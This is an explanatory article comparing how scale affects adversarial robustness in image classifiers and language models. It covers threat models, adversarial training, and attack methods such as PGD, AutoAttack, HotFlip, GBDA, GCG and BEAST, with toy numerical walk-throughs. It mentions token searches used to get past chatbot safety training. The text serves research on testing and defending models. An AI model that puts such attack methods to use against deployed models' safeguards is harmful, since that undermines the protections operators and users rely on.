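# Adversarial robustness and scale in image models and language models

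## The reported difference and the ideas needed to examine it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters, then in neural networks that label images, and more recently in language models, which read and write text. Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, favourable or unfavourable film reviews, and cats or trucks. Larger models trained on more data usually make fewer ordinary mistakes, and researchers have long asked whether this increase in scale also makes them harder to fool.

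Image models reportedly become more robust with scale, but with limits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained image classifiers of many sizes to resist attack. They found that robustness rises predictably with model size, data and computing power, although their fitted curves level off near 90%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models under a much less constrained kind of attack. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of attacks that succeeded, while a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a drop of about 3 points.

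In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) call the earlier evidence on language models mixed, and in their own experiments larger classifiers were sometimes, but not always, more robust than smaller ones. Later results are also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that, among versions of a text-scoring model with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports that robustness rose with capacity among language models that could already do the task, but its attack mislabelled some of the worked examples in the prompt, which is very different from making small changes to an image's pixels.

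The two bodies of work seem to conflict on how model size affects adversarial robustness. They may not have measured the same thing, and checking this requires defining some terms.

### Attacks and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that almost invisible changes to photographs could make an image network label a whole set of them as ostriches. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network's answer changed to "gibbon".

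The added pattern looks like noise but does far more harm than random noise. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits barely readable. A tailored change roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Spam is an older and plainer example in text. A spammer adds words that are common in legitimate mail. A human reader still sees an advertisement, but a filter that weighs the words may let it through. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004. A review of Bayesian methods with the same main title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), reports results for the mildest version of the attack, which adds one legitimate-looking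 word to each spam message. A standard filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%, though results varied widely between repetitions.

A threat model states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. In the spam example, the attacker may add one word but may not delete anything. For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. It is given as a fraction of 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *A Comprehensive Analysis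 of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) uses black-box attacks on six filters and describes that setting as often the most realistic, since a spammer can send messages and see what happens but usually cannot inspect the filter.

No attack budget guarantees that the correct answer stays the same, so researchers have to check. Howe and colleagues read a random sample of attacked texts for tasks whose design did not already determine whether the answer had changed. Zimmerli and colleagues, who let attackers make clearly visible changes, showed partly masked images to six people, who still named the object correctly more than 93% of the time.

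Two scores are in common use. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs handled correctly before the attack that the model handles wrongly after it. If the attacker leaves alone whatever the model already gets wrong, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

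where clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. The spam filter caught 81% of spam before the attack and 50% after it. Its robust accuracy on spam was therefore 50%, and the attack success rate was about 38%, assuming that the extra word never helped the filter.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. Suppose one classifier has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack fools it on 40% of the inputs it had classified correctly, while another has a clean accuracy of 70% and the attack fools it on 30% of the inputs it had classified correctly. The first has the higher robust accuracy, 57% to 49%, but the second has the lower attack success rate. This matters here because Bartoldson and colleagues report robust accuracy and Howe and colleagues report attack success rate.

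Either score also depends on the quality of the attack. When one attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for a given threat model, and the true value can be much lower.

### Images have a natural distance and texts do not

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If δ is the list of changes to those numbers, two measures of its size are common:

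$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. A change can be small by one measure and large by the other. Turning one colour value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on both measures. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of their range, gives an l-infinity size of only 0.03 but an l2 size of 1.74. Bartoldson and colleagues use an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which rules out the large change to one value but allows the faint change to all of them.

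Budgets are also hard to compare across image sizes. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the usual l-infinity budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses this budget. But at a common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values to change as a CIFAR-10 image, so even with the smaller budget, the largest allowed change is about 3.5 times as large in l2.

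A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 30,000. One standard encoding makes this explicit by representing each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the token's own position, which puts any two different tokens the same distance apart.

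Counting the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) between two texts gives a distance, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that deleting a negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" turns it into praise, so a classifier that changes its answer after that edit is correct. Readers also tend to notice a changed letter or word, whereas they rarely notice a small change to pixels.

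*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) notes that, because text changes only in discrete steps, it is unclear how to measure the distance between a text and its altered version, and an attacker cannot directly follow gradients to alter the text.

Before processing a token, a language model converts it into an embedding, a list of real numbers set for that token during training. The real-valued vectors inside a model are called activations, and the most important here are those just after the embedding step. An experimenter with white-box access can add small changes to activations, much as they could to pixels. The sender of an email cannot, because, as Belinkov and Glass note, the altered vector generally does not correspond to any word that could be typed.

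Threat models for text therefore tend to differ from those for images. In the attacks that Howe and colleagues use, the attacker appends 10 or 25 tokens to the original message. The attacker can choose these tokens freely but can't change the rest of the text, whereas an l-infinity budget lets an attacker change every pixel value in an image slightly.

### Training against attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training: training on inputs attacked during training, so that the model learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual mathematical form:

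$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution these pairs come from. The model f has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The max is the attacker's part, which finds the change δ in the permitted set 𝒮 that gives this model the highest loss on this image. The set 𝒮 is the part of the threat model that specifies what may change and by how much. With the budget above, it contains every δ whose l-infinity norm is at most 8/255. The symbol 𝔼 averages the worst-case loss over images. The min is the defender's part, which chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible. In practice, the training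 program attacks the current model, updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats.

If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model. But nobody computes the maximum exactly for a large network. Training approximates it with a short search, which may miss the worst change. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten search steps per image, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The formula also covers only changes within 𝒮.

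For text, x + δ has no direct meaning, since one cannot add 0.03 to a word. The same idea works if the attacker picks an altered text x′ from a list of permitted rewrites of x. The defender's part stays the same, but the attacker must now search through sequences of tokens.

### Different things called scale, and different things called transfer

A scaling trend describes how robustness changes as some quantity grows, and that quantity differs between studies. It may be the number of parameters or the amount of training data, counted in images or tokens. It may be adversarial-training compute, which a developer uses to train a model against attacks, or attack compute, which an attacker uses on each attempt. It may also be reasoning time, the work a model does between receiving an input and answering, typically by writing out intermediate steps. A developer can increase reasoning time without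 changing the model's parameters.

These quantities often change together, so a trend that seems to come from one may come from another. Across the 36 image models that Zimmerli and colleagues compared, model size and dataset size had a correlation of 0.59, so the 3-point fall associated with ten times the data partly reflects larger models. The quantities can also move in opposite directions. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models need fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to reach a given robustness, but more compute. Compute matters even when the attack is fixed, because each query to a larger model uses more of it, so an attacker with a given amount of compute can make fewer attempts.

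"Transfer" also has several meanings. Vassilev and colleagues use it for an attack built on one model that also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this when they tested networks on digits altered to fool a different network and found error rates from 2% to 87%. Howe and colleagues write of "robustness transfer" when training against one attack also protects a model against a different one. In machine learning generally, transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task for another, as when a developer turns a general language model into a spam filter. From here on, "transfer" refers only to attacks that carry over between models, "generalisation" to robustness that extends to unseen attacks, and "fine-tuning" to adapting a trained model to a new task.

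### Five candidate explanations

Several factors could produce a clean trend for images and a noisy one for text, and more than one may contribute.

- The search explanation: text models look robust, or show noisy trends, because attacks on tokens are poor at finding the failures that exist.
- The constraint explanation: the trends differ because image studies and text studies allow the attacker different kinds of change.
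- The dimension explanation: vulnerability follows from how many input dimensions (separately adjustable numbers) or bits the attacker controls, relative to the size of the output.
- The training explanation: the trends differ because most image studies train their models against attacks and many text studies do not.
- The capability explanation: larger language models understand more inputs and follow more instructions, including an attacker's.

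## How attacks are found in pixels and in tokens

The search explanation is based on a difference in how attackers find failures. An attacker can follow the gradient in small steps when changing an image, but with text the gradient gives only a rough guess about which token to try next, and the attacker has to check each guess by running the model again.

### Projected gradient descent on pixels

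The usual attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing. It is an approximate way of solving the inner maximisation in the adversarial-training formula. The attacker starts from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

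Each round begins with a forward pass, which runs the classifier on the current image, and a backward pass, which works back through the network to compute the gradient ∇L. The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The function sgn keeps only the sign, so every value moves by the same small step α in whichever direction increases the loss. Moving some values less would save nothing, because an l-infinity budget counts only the largest change. The projection Π then takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the edge of the budget. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

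A linear classifier on six pixels shows how small changes add up. Suppose each pixel value is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1 to get a score. It labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero and "truck" otherwise.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
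| Original value (of 255) | 204 | 102 | 153 | 153 | 102 | 51 |
| Value after the attack | 196 | 110 | 145 | 161 | 94 | 59 |

The original score is 0.20, so the label is "cat". To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones. Each step changes every pixel by 2/255, within a total budget of 8/255 per pixel. The absolute values of the weights sum to 8, so each step lowers the score by 8 times 2/255, or about 0.063. The score goes from 0.20 to 0.14, 0.07, 0.01 and −0.05, and the fourth step flips the label to "truck". A fifth step would take every pixel 10/255 from its original value, and the projection would bring it back to 8/255. Changing only pixel 5, one of the two with the largest weights, by the full 8/255 would have lowered the score by only 0.06.

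The largest possible change in the score is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it grows with the number of pixels. Random noise changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had weights of equal size, the largest possible change would be about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) the change from a typical random pattern of plus and minus ε.

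For a linear classifier, one step of size ε works as well as four small ones because the gradient is the same everywhere. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used on the panda image. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so recomputing it after each small step usually finds a stronger attack.

PGD could still get stuck at a poor solution. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at images far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

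### AutoAttack and the value of a standard test

Researchers often ran PGD badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two common choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. This loss depends on the probability that the model assigns to the right label. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 can push the probability that close to 1 without changing any of the model's answers, so the model is no more robust than before.

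AutoAttack, their replacement, combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any one of them succeeds.

- The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best image found so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
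- Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The basic form of the second attack's loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{highest wrong score} - \text{correct score}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}$$

Multiplying every class score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%.

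Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. Two CIFAR-10 defences had reported robust accuracies of 66.9% and 62.5%, but AutoAttack reduced the first to 26.9% and the second only to 59.5%. A weak attack can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, including models compared in a scaling trend.

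AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it doesn't need to be tuned for each model. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to build a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, and they invite attacks tailored to individual defences as a further check. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work finding that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to detect and that the attack is sensitive to image resolution. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimum test.

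### Why the same step fails on text

Running PGD on a language model's embeddings generally produces a vector that matches no token. Replacing that vector with the nearest token's embedding after each step can undo the step. If the nearest other token is one unit away and each step covers a tenth of a unit, the original token is still the nearest after every step, so the text never changes. With a step long enough to reach another token, the gradient may no longer accurately predict how the loss changes.

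Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but used it only to rank possible swaps. If a token has embedding e_a and a candidate replacement has embedding e_b, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_{e_a} L$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the current token and its replacement. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Computing the exact loss for each replacement would take about 500,000 forward passes for ten positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

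Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a news classifier that read individual characters. By combining several character swaps, they made it give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of test articles. They also swapped whole words in reviews to attack a sentiment classifier, but under strict rules to preserve meaning, they succeeded on only 2% of the reviews.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made text continuous. Their method, GBDA, gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the weighted average of the token embeddings. A position might be 70% "film" and 30% "movie". Probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. During the search, a random sampling technique called Gumbel-softmax keeps each position close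 to a single token. The attacker then draws real texts from the final probabilities until one fools the model, since some may not.

GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a news-sorting task. The best earlier attack had reduced it to 10.6%. Guo and colleagues point out that attacks on image models could already bring accuracy to zero on almost every task.

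In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) returned to real tokens with ARCA, a coordinate search that changes one position at a time and holds the rest fixed. They designed it to find surprising pairs of prompts and outputs, such as a French prompt that a model continues in English. ARCA ranks the vocabulary by an estimate like HotFlip's, then runs the model on the highest-ranked tokens to get their exact scores. Jones and colleagues suspected that a single gradient is a poor guide to distant tokens, so ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens. In their tests, this worked better than using only the gradient at the current token, and ARCA found more of the target behaviours than GBDA did.

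### One round of greedy coordinate gradient, with numbers

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Like ARCA, it ranks tokens by gradient and then checks some of them exactly, but it considers swaps at all positions in every round. The attacker shortlists the k most promising tokens for each position, draws a batch of candidates that each change one token, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best.

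A toy sentiment classifier is enough to follow a round. Its vocabulary has five words, and each has an embedding u that is a single number: "dull" is −1, "seat" is 0, "ticket" is 1, "popcorn" is 2 and "usher" is 4. The review is the single word "dull", which the classifier correctly labels unfavourable. The attacker may append two words, and none of the five turns the review into praise. The score, which is positive for "favourable", is

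$$s = -0.8 + v - \tfrac{1}{4}v^2, \qquad v = u_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_2$$

where u₁ and u₂ are the embeddings of the appended words and −0.8 comes from the review itself. The attacker starts with "seat seat", so v is 0 and the score is −0.80. The slope there is 1 for the first appended word and ¼ for the second, which gives the estimates below.

| Swap | Estimated change | True change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
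| First word to "usher" | +4.00 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| First word to "popcorn" | +2.00 | +1.00 | **+0.20** |
| First word to "ticket" | +1.00 | +0.75 | −0.05 |
| First word to "dull" | −1.00 | −1.25 | −2.05 |
| Second word to "usher" | +1.00 | +0.75 | −0.05 |
| Second word to "popcorn" | +0.50 | +0.44 | −0.36 |
| Second word to "ticket" | +0.25 | +0.23 | −0.57 |
| Second word to "dull" | −0.25 | −0.27 | −1.07 |

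With k = 2, the shortlist for each position is "usher" and "popcorn", which makes four candidates. The attacker tests all four and keeps "popcorn" in the first position, which gives +0.20 and flips the label to "favourable".

The gradient wrongly ranked putting "usher" in the first position well above every other swap. That swap achieves nothing, because the score rises at first and then falls back as v grows. The gradient's estimates are nearly right for the smallest moves and worst for the largest one. The attack still worked because the attacker checked the exact scores of several candidates for each position. With k = 1, the attacker would have tested only "usher" in each position and finished the round at −0.05, with the review still classified correctly.

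Token search can get stuck before it finds a good text, even when it checks swaps exactly. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used token search to find texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They describe this task as highly prone to local minima, which are texts that no single swap can improve even though better texts exist. Their GCG runs from different starting texts often ended with very different losses, whereas Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs all ended with nearly the same loss. The comparison is loose because activating a feature is a different goal from fooling a classifier, but it supports the view that token search often stops short of the best attack.

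*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients. It builds the added text from left to right using beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once. At each step, a language model proposes likely next tokens for each partial text, and the attacker scores all the extended versions and keeps the best. Sadasivan and colleagues report that this is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based token search. But BEAST never changes an earlier token, and it considers only tokens to which the proposing model assigns high probability.

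### Pixels are whole numbers too

Digital images are discrete, as text is, so discreteness alone does not explain the difference between finding attacks in pixels and in tokens. PGD computes fractional pixel values, and saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds them to whole numbers.

Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, or 0.5/255, which is a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In the six-pixel example, rounding could change the score by at most 0.016, too little to undo an attack that ended at −0.05. That attack needs no rounding anyway, because it moves whole-number values by exactly 8. Rounding does little harm because neighbouring values, such as red values of 145 and 146, are almost indistinguishable.

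Token numbers are arbitrary, so rounding one would make no sense. Embeddings place some related words near each other, but the steps between words are usually large. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, there are up to 17 values to choose from. Ebrahimi and colleagues could rarely build an attack on words, because their rules allowed so few substitutes.

Images would have the same difficulty if their values were coarse enough. If every pixel were either black or white, a budget of 8/255 would permit no change, and any attack would have to flip whole pixels. The difficulty with text is therefore its lack of close neighbours. An attacker who may append any ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 still has about 10⁴⁷ texts to choose from, and many of them may fool the model, but the attacker can't move towards them in arbitrarily small steps.

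### What the search costs

Counting passes through the model gives a rough comparison of how much computation attacks need. Howe and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so computing one gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. The table uses this estimate for several attacks on a single input. The long GCG run uses the settings in *Talking Nonsense* (2024), with 256 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds. The shorter GCG runs and the BEAST run use settings from Howe and colleagues, who tested 128 candidates per GCG round.

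| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| AutoAttack, if every part fails | about 6,900 | about 1,900 | about 10,700 |
| BEAST, 25 tokens | about 1,225 | 0 | about 1,225 |
| GCG, 10 rounds | 1,290 | 10 | 1,310 |
| GCG, 64 rounds | 8,256 | 64 | 8,384 |
| GCG, 1,000 rounds | 257,000 | 1,000 | 259,000 |

The long GCG run takes about 8,600 times as many passes as ten-step PGD, and even the ten-round version takes 44 times as many. These ratios don't translate directly into running time, because computers can process many candidates in parallel and an attack on the end of a text can reuse the model's work on the unchanged beginning. The BEAST figure also leaves out the small separate model that Howe and colleagues used to propose tokens.

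The gap in compute between image and text attacks is smaller for testing a finished model than the PGD figure suggests. Testing an image that resists every part of AutoAttack takes more compute than running 64 rounds of GCG on a text. But image researchers run that test only once per test image, and during training, when the attack has to run repeatedly, they can use PGD, which takes much less compute.

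By the same rule, an ordinary training step takes three units per example. Ten-step PGD raises that to 33, a factor of 11, close to the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues reported. A 64-round GCG attack raises it by a factor of about 2,800. Howe and colleagues therefore attacked only 200 new examples in each round of adversarial training and mixed them with earlier attacked examples and clean ones. They began with 8 GCG iterations per attack and increased this to 64 during training. Their largest Pythia model, with about 12 billion parameters, had five such rounds, so it saw only about 1,000 newly attacked texts. Training on images with PGD can include a new attack on every image each time it is used. The search and training explanations are connected here, because a search that takes more compute also leads to less adversarial training.

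Replacing the full search with a faster method during training gives up some protection. Ebrahimi and colleagues saved training time by making all the character swaps at once after a single backward pass, then tested the classifier with their full search. This training reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 69%. Adding adversarial noise to the embeddings instead, which needs no search over characters, reduced it only to 87%, so resisting small changes to vectors did not make that classifier resistant to real changes to the text.

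### How far newer methods narrow the gap

Several groups have tried to make the search faster or more effective. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient from the model's activations. They tested this by changing the embeddings of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. A one-step attack succeeded on 6.8% of test prompts with the predicted gradient and 12.6% with the exact one, but the predicted version was about 12 times as fast, so it produced 532% more successful attacks per second. With ten steps, the success rate rose to 35.6% with the exact gradient but fell to 3.9% with the predicted one.

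The saving would also reduce GCG's compute only slightly. With 128 candidates per round, the backward pass accounts for two of the 131 units of compute, and GCG still has to run the forward passes that check the candidates.

Attacks that work on continuous vectors avoid most of those checks, but *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) notes that they lose precision when the result is converted back into real tokens. Cardoso and colleagues combined two existing ideas by running a beam search and then refining the result with gradient-guided swaps. This beat both GCG and BEAST on their feature-activation task, which suggests that neither of those methods finds the best available text.

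*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a shared software framework for token search, is the nearest thing text has to RobustBench. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that researchers usually test each new method on different models and under different conditions, so nobody can tell which search is strongest. When they gave 14 methods the same amount of computation, some little-used ones beat the current defaults. Their benchmark tests attempts to get past chatbots' safety training, and the ranking could differ for spam or sentiment classifiers. Even so, a scaling study that relies on standard GCG probably overstates how robust its models are. Measuring by how much requires a case where researchers already know that failures exist, such as a model that they can attack through both pictures and text.

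## Scaling laws for adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10

Attacks on images take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of image models against them and measure how robustness changes with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did this for CIFAR-10. They wanted to know why the best accuracy under attack was only about 71% on such a simple dataset, when the best ordinary classifiers were right on nearly 100% of clean images.

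### The training runs

The team carried out 238 training runs. They fitted their scaling laws using eight WideResNets, which are convolutional image networks with adjustable depth and width. These ranged from 6 million to 316 million parameters.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team used image generators to make more. They trained models on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and, with rare exceptions, showed each image only once, so longer runs used more new images.

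They also varied the quality of the synthetic images, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID means a closer match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They made the worse sets by running one generator for fewer refinement steps.

Perturbations were limited to 8/255 throughout, with ten PGD steps in training and 40 in the tests used for the scaling laws. Every model was therefore trained against the kind of attack used to test it, so the results show how adversarial training scales but not whether larger models are more robust without it.

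### The fitted law

The team's main formula predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the quality of that data:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is a test-set loss that combines the error on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

The first term is the loss that a larger model could remove, and the second is the loss that more images could remove. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E′ is the loss that remains with an infinitely large model and unlimited images of a given quality.

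Image quality enters through B′ and E′. With the fitted constants, the formula becomes

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images have a higher FID, which raises the last term, so the loss levels off at a higher value. They also shrink the middle term, because extra data can remove less of the loss.

The team first fitted the five basic constants to 40 runs on their best images, then fitted the two quality exponents to runs on three other sets. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two held-out sets. The formula fitted poorly when they included the worst images. They also left out runs in which models with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because these models did worse than the formula predicts.

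### What a tenfold increase buys

The team used a straight line to convert loss into robust accuracy under PGD:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The table applies both formulas to images with an FID of 1.65, the best that the team had.

| Parameters | Images | Model term | Data term | E′ | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 10 million | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 61.8% |
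| 300 million | 10 million | 0.062 | 0.185 | 0.561 | 0.808 | 65.2% |
| 300 million | 100 million | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.732 | 70.9% |
| 3 billion | 1 billion | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.561 | 0.661 | 76.2% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |

Making the model ten times larger divides the model term by 10^0.24, about 1.74, and adds 3.4 percentage points. Using ten times as many images then adds another 5.7 points. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two steps together take 100 times as much compute and add 9.1 points. The next hundredfold increase adds only 5.3 points and goes well beyond the sizes the team tested.

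The exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are almost equal, so a developer with more compute should increase model size and data at about the same rate. Better images also improve accuracy. With 300 million parameters and 100 million images, reducing FID from 1.65 to zero would raise predicted accuracy from 70.9% to 74.4%.

### A new record and a predicted ceiling

According to these scaling laws, the earlier leading models were too large for the amount of data they had trained on. The team tested this by using the same compute to train a smaller model on more images. Their model, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for an earlier WideResNet with 267 million. This comparison doesn't show that robustness falls with size, because the smaller model also had more training data.

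Their largest model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, while the previous best robust accuracy was 71.07%. For a model and dataset of that size, the formulas above predict about 73.6% under PGD. Accuracy under PGD is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the prediction was about one point too low. The model was larger than any used to fit the formulas. Its training data also included some real CIFAR-10 images, which may have helped.

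The team's estimate that robustness levels off near 90% comes from E′. With hypothetical perfect synthetic images, E′ is 0.48, which converts to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. The same calculation gives about 84% for the best images they actually had, and about 76% for images with an FID of 6.79, which their generator produced when they ran it for seven steps instead of 20.

The ceiling also depends on the formula. The team fitted a more complex one in which poor data can limit a model sooner. With perfect images, its lowest possible loss was 0.52, or about 87% accuracy by the same conversion. They also fitted a simple power law relating loss to compute, which has no ceiling. For one set of images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the main formula's minimum of 0.56 for those images. The best run was about ten percentage points below the 84% ceiling, so these experiments can't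 show which formula is right at much larger scales.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the compute used for their record model, and they estimate it would take 25,000 high-end AI chips roughly 3,000 years. The estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy, because at this scale accuracy barely rises with more compute. Their scaling law, with its published constants, predicts 88.7% robust accuracy at 10³⁰ operations, and aiming for 88% instead would cut the compute by a factor of about 80.

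### Images that people also get wrong

The ceiling could be below 100% because the fitted formula is flawed or because some of the attacked images are impossible to label correctly. To find out, three people from the research group labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the group's record model. They rated their confidence, then did the same for the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4, which can read images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

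Average human accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images that the model misclassified was about 25% lower than on the originals. The team assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 attacked images, which the model had classified correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 correctly labeled 44% of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.31% by the same method.

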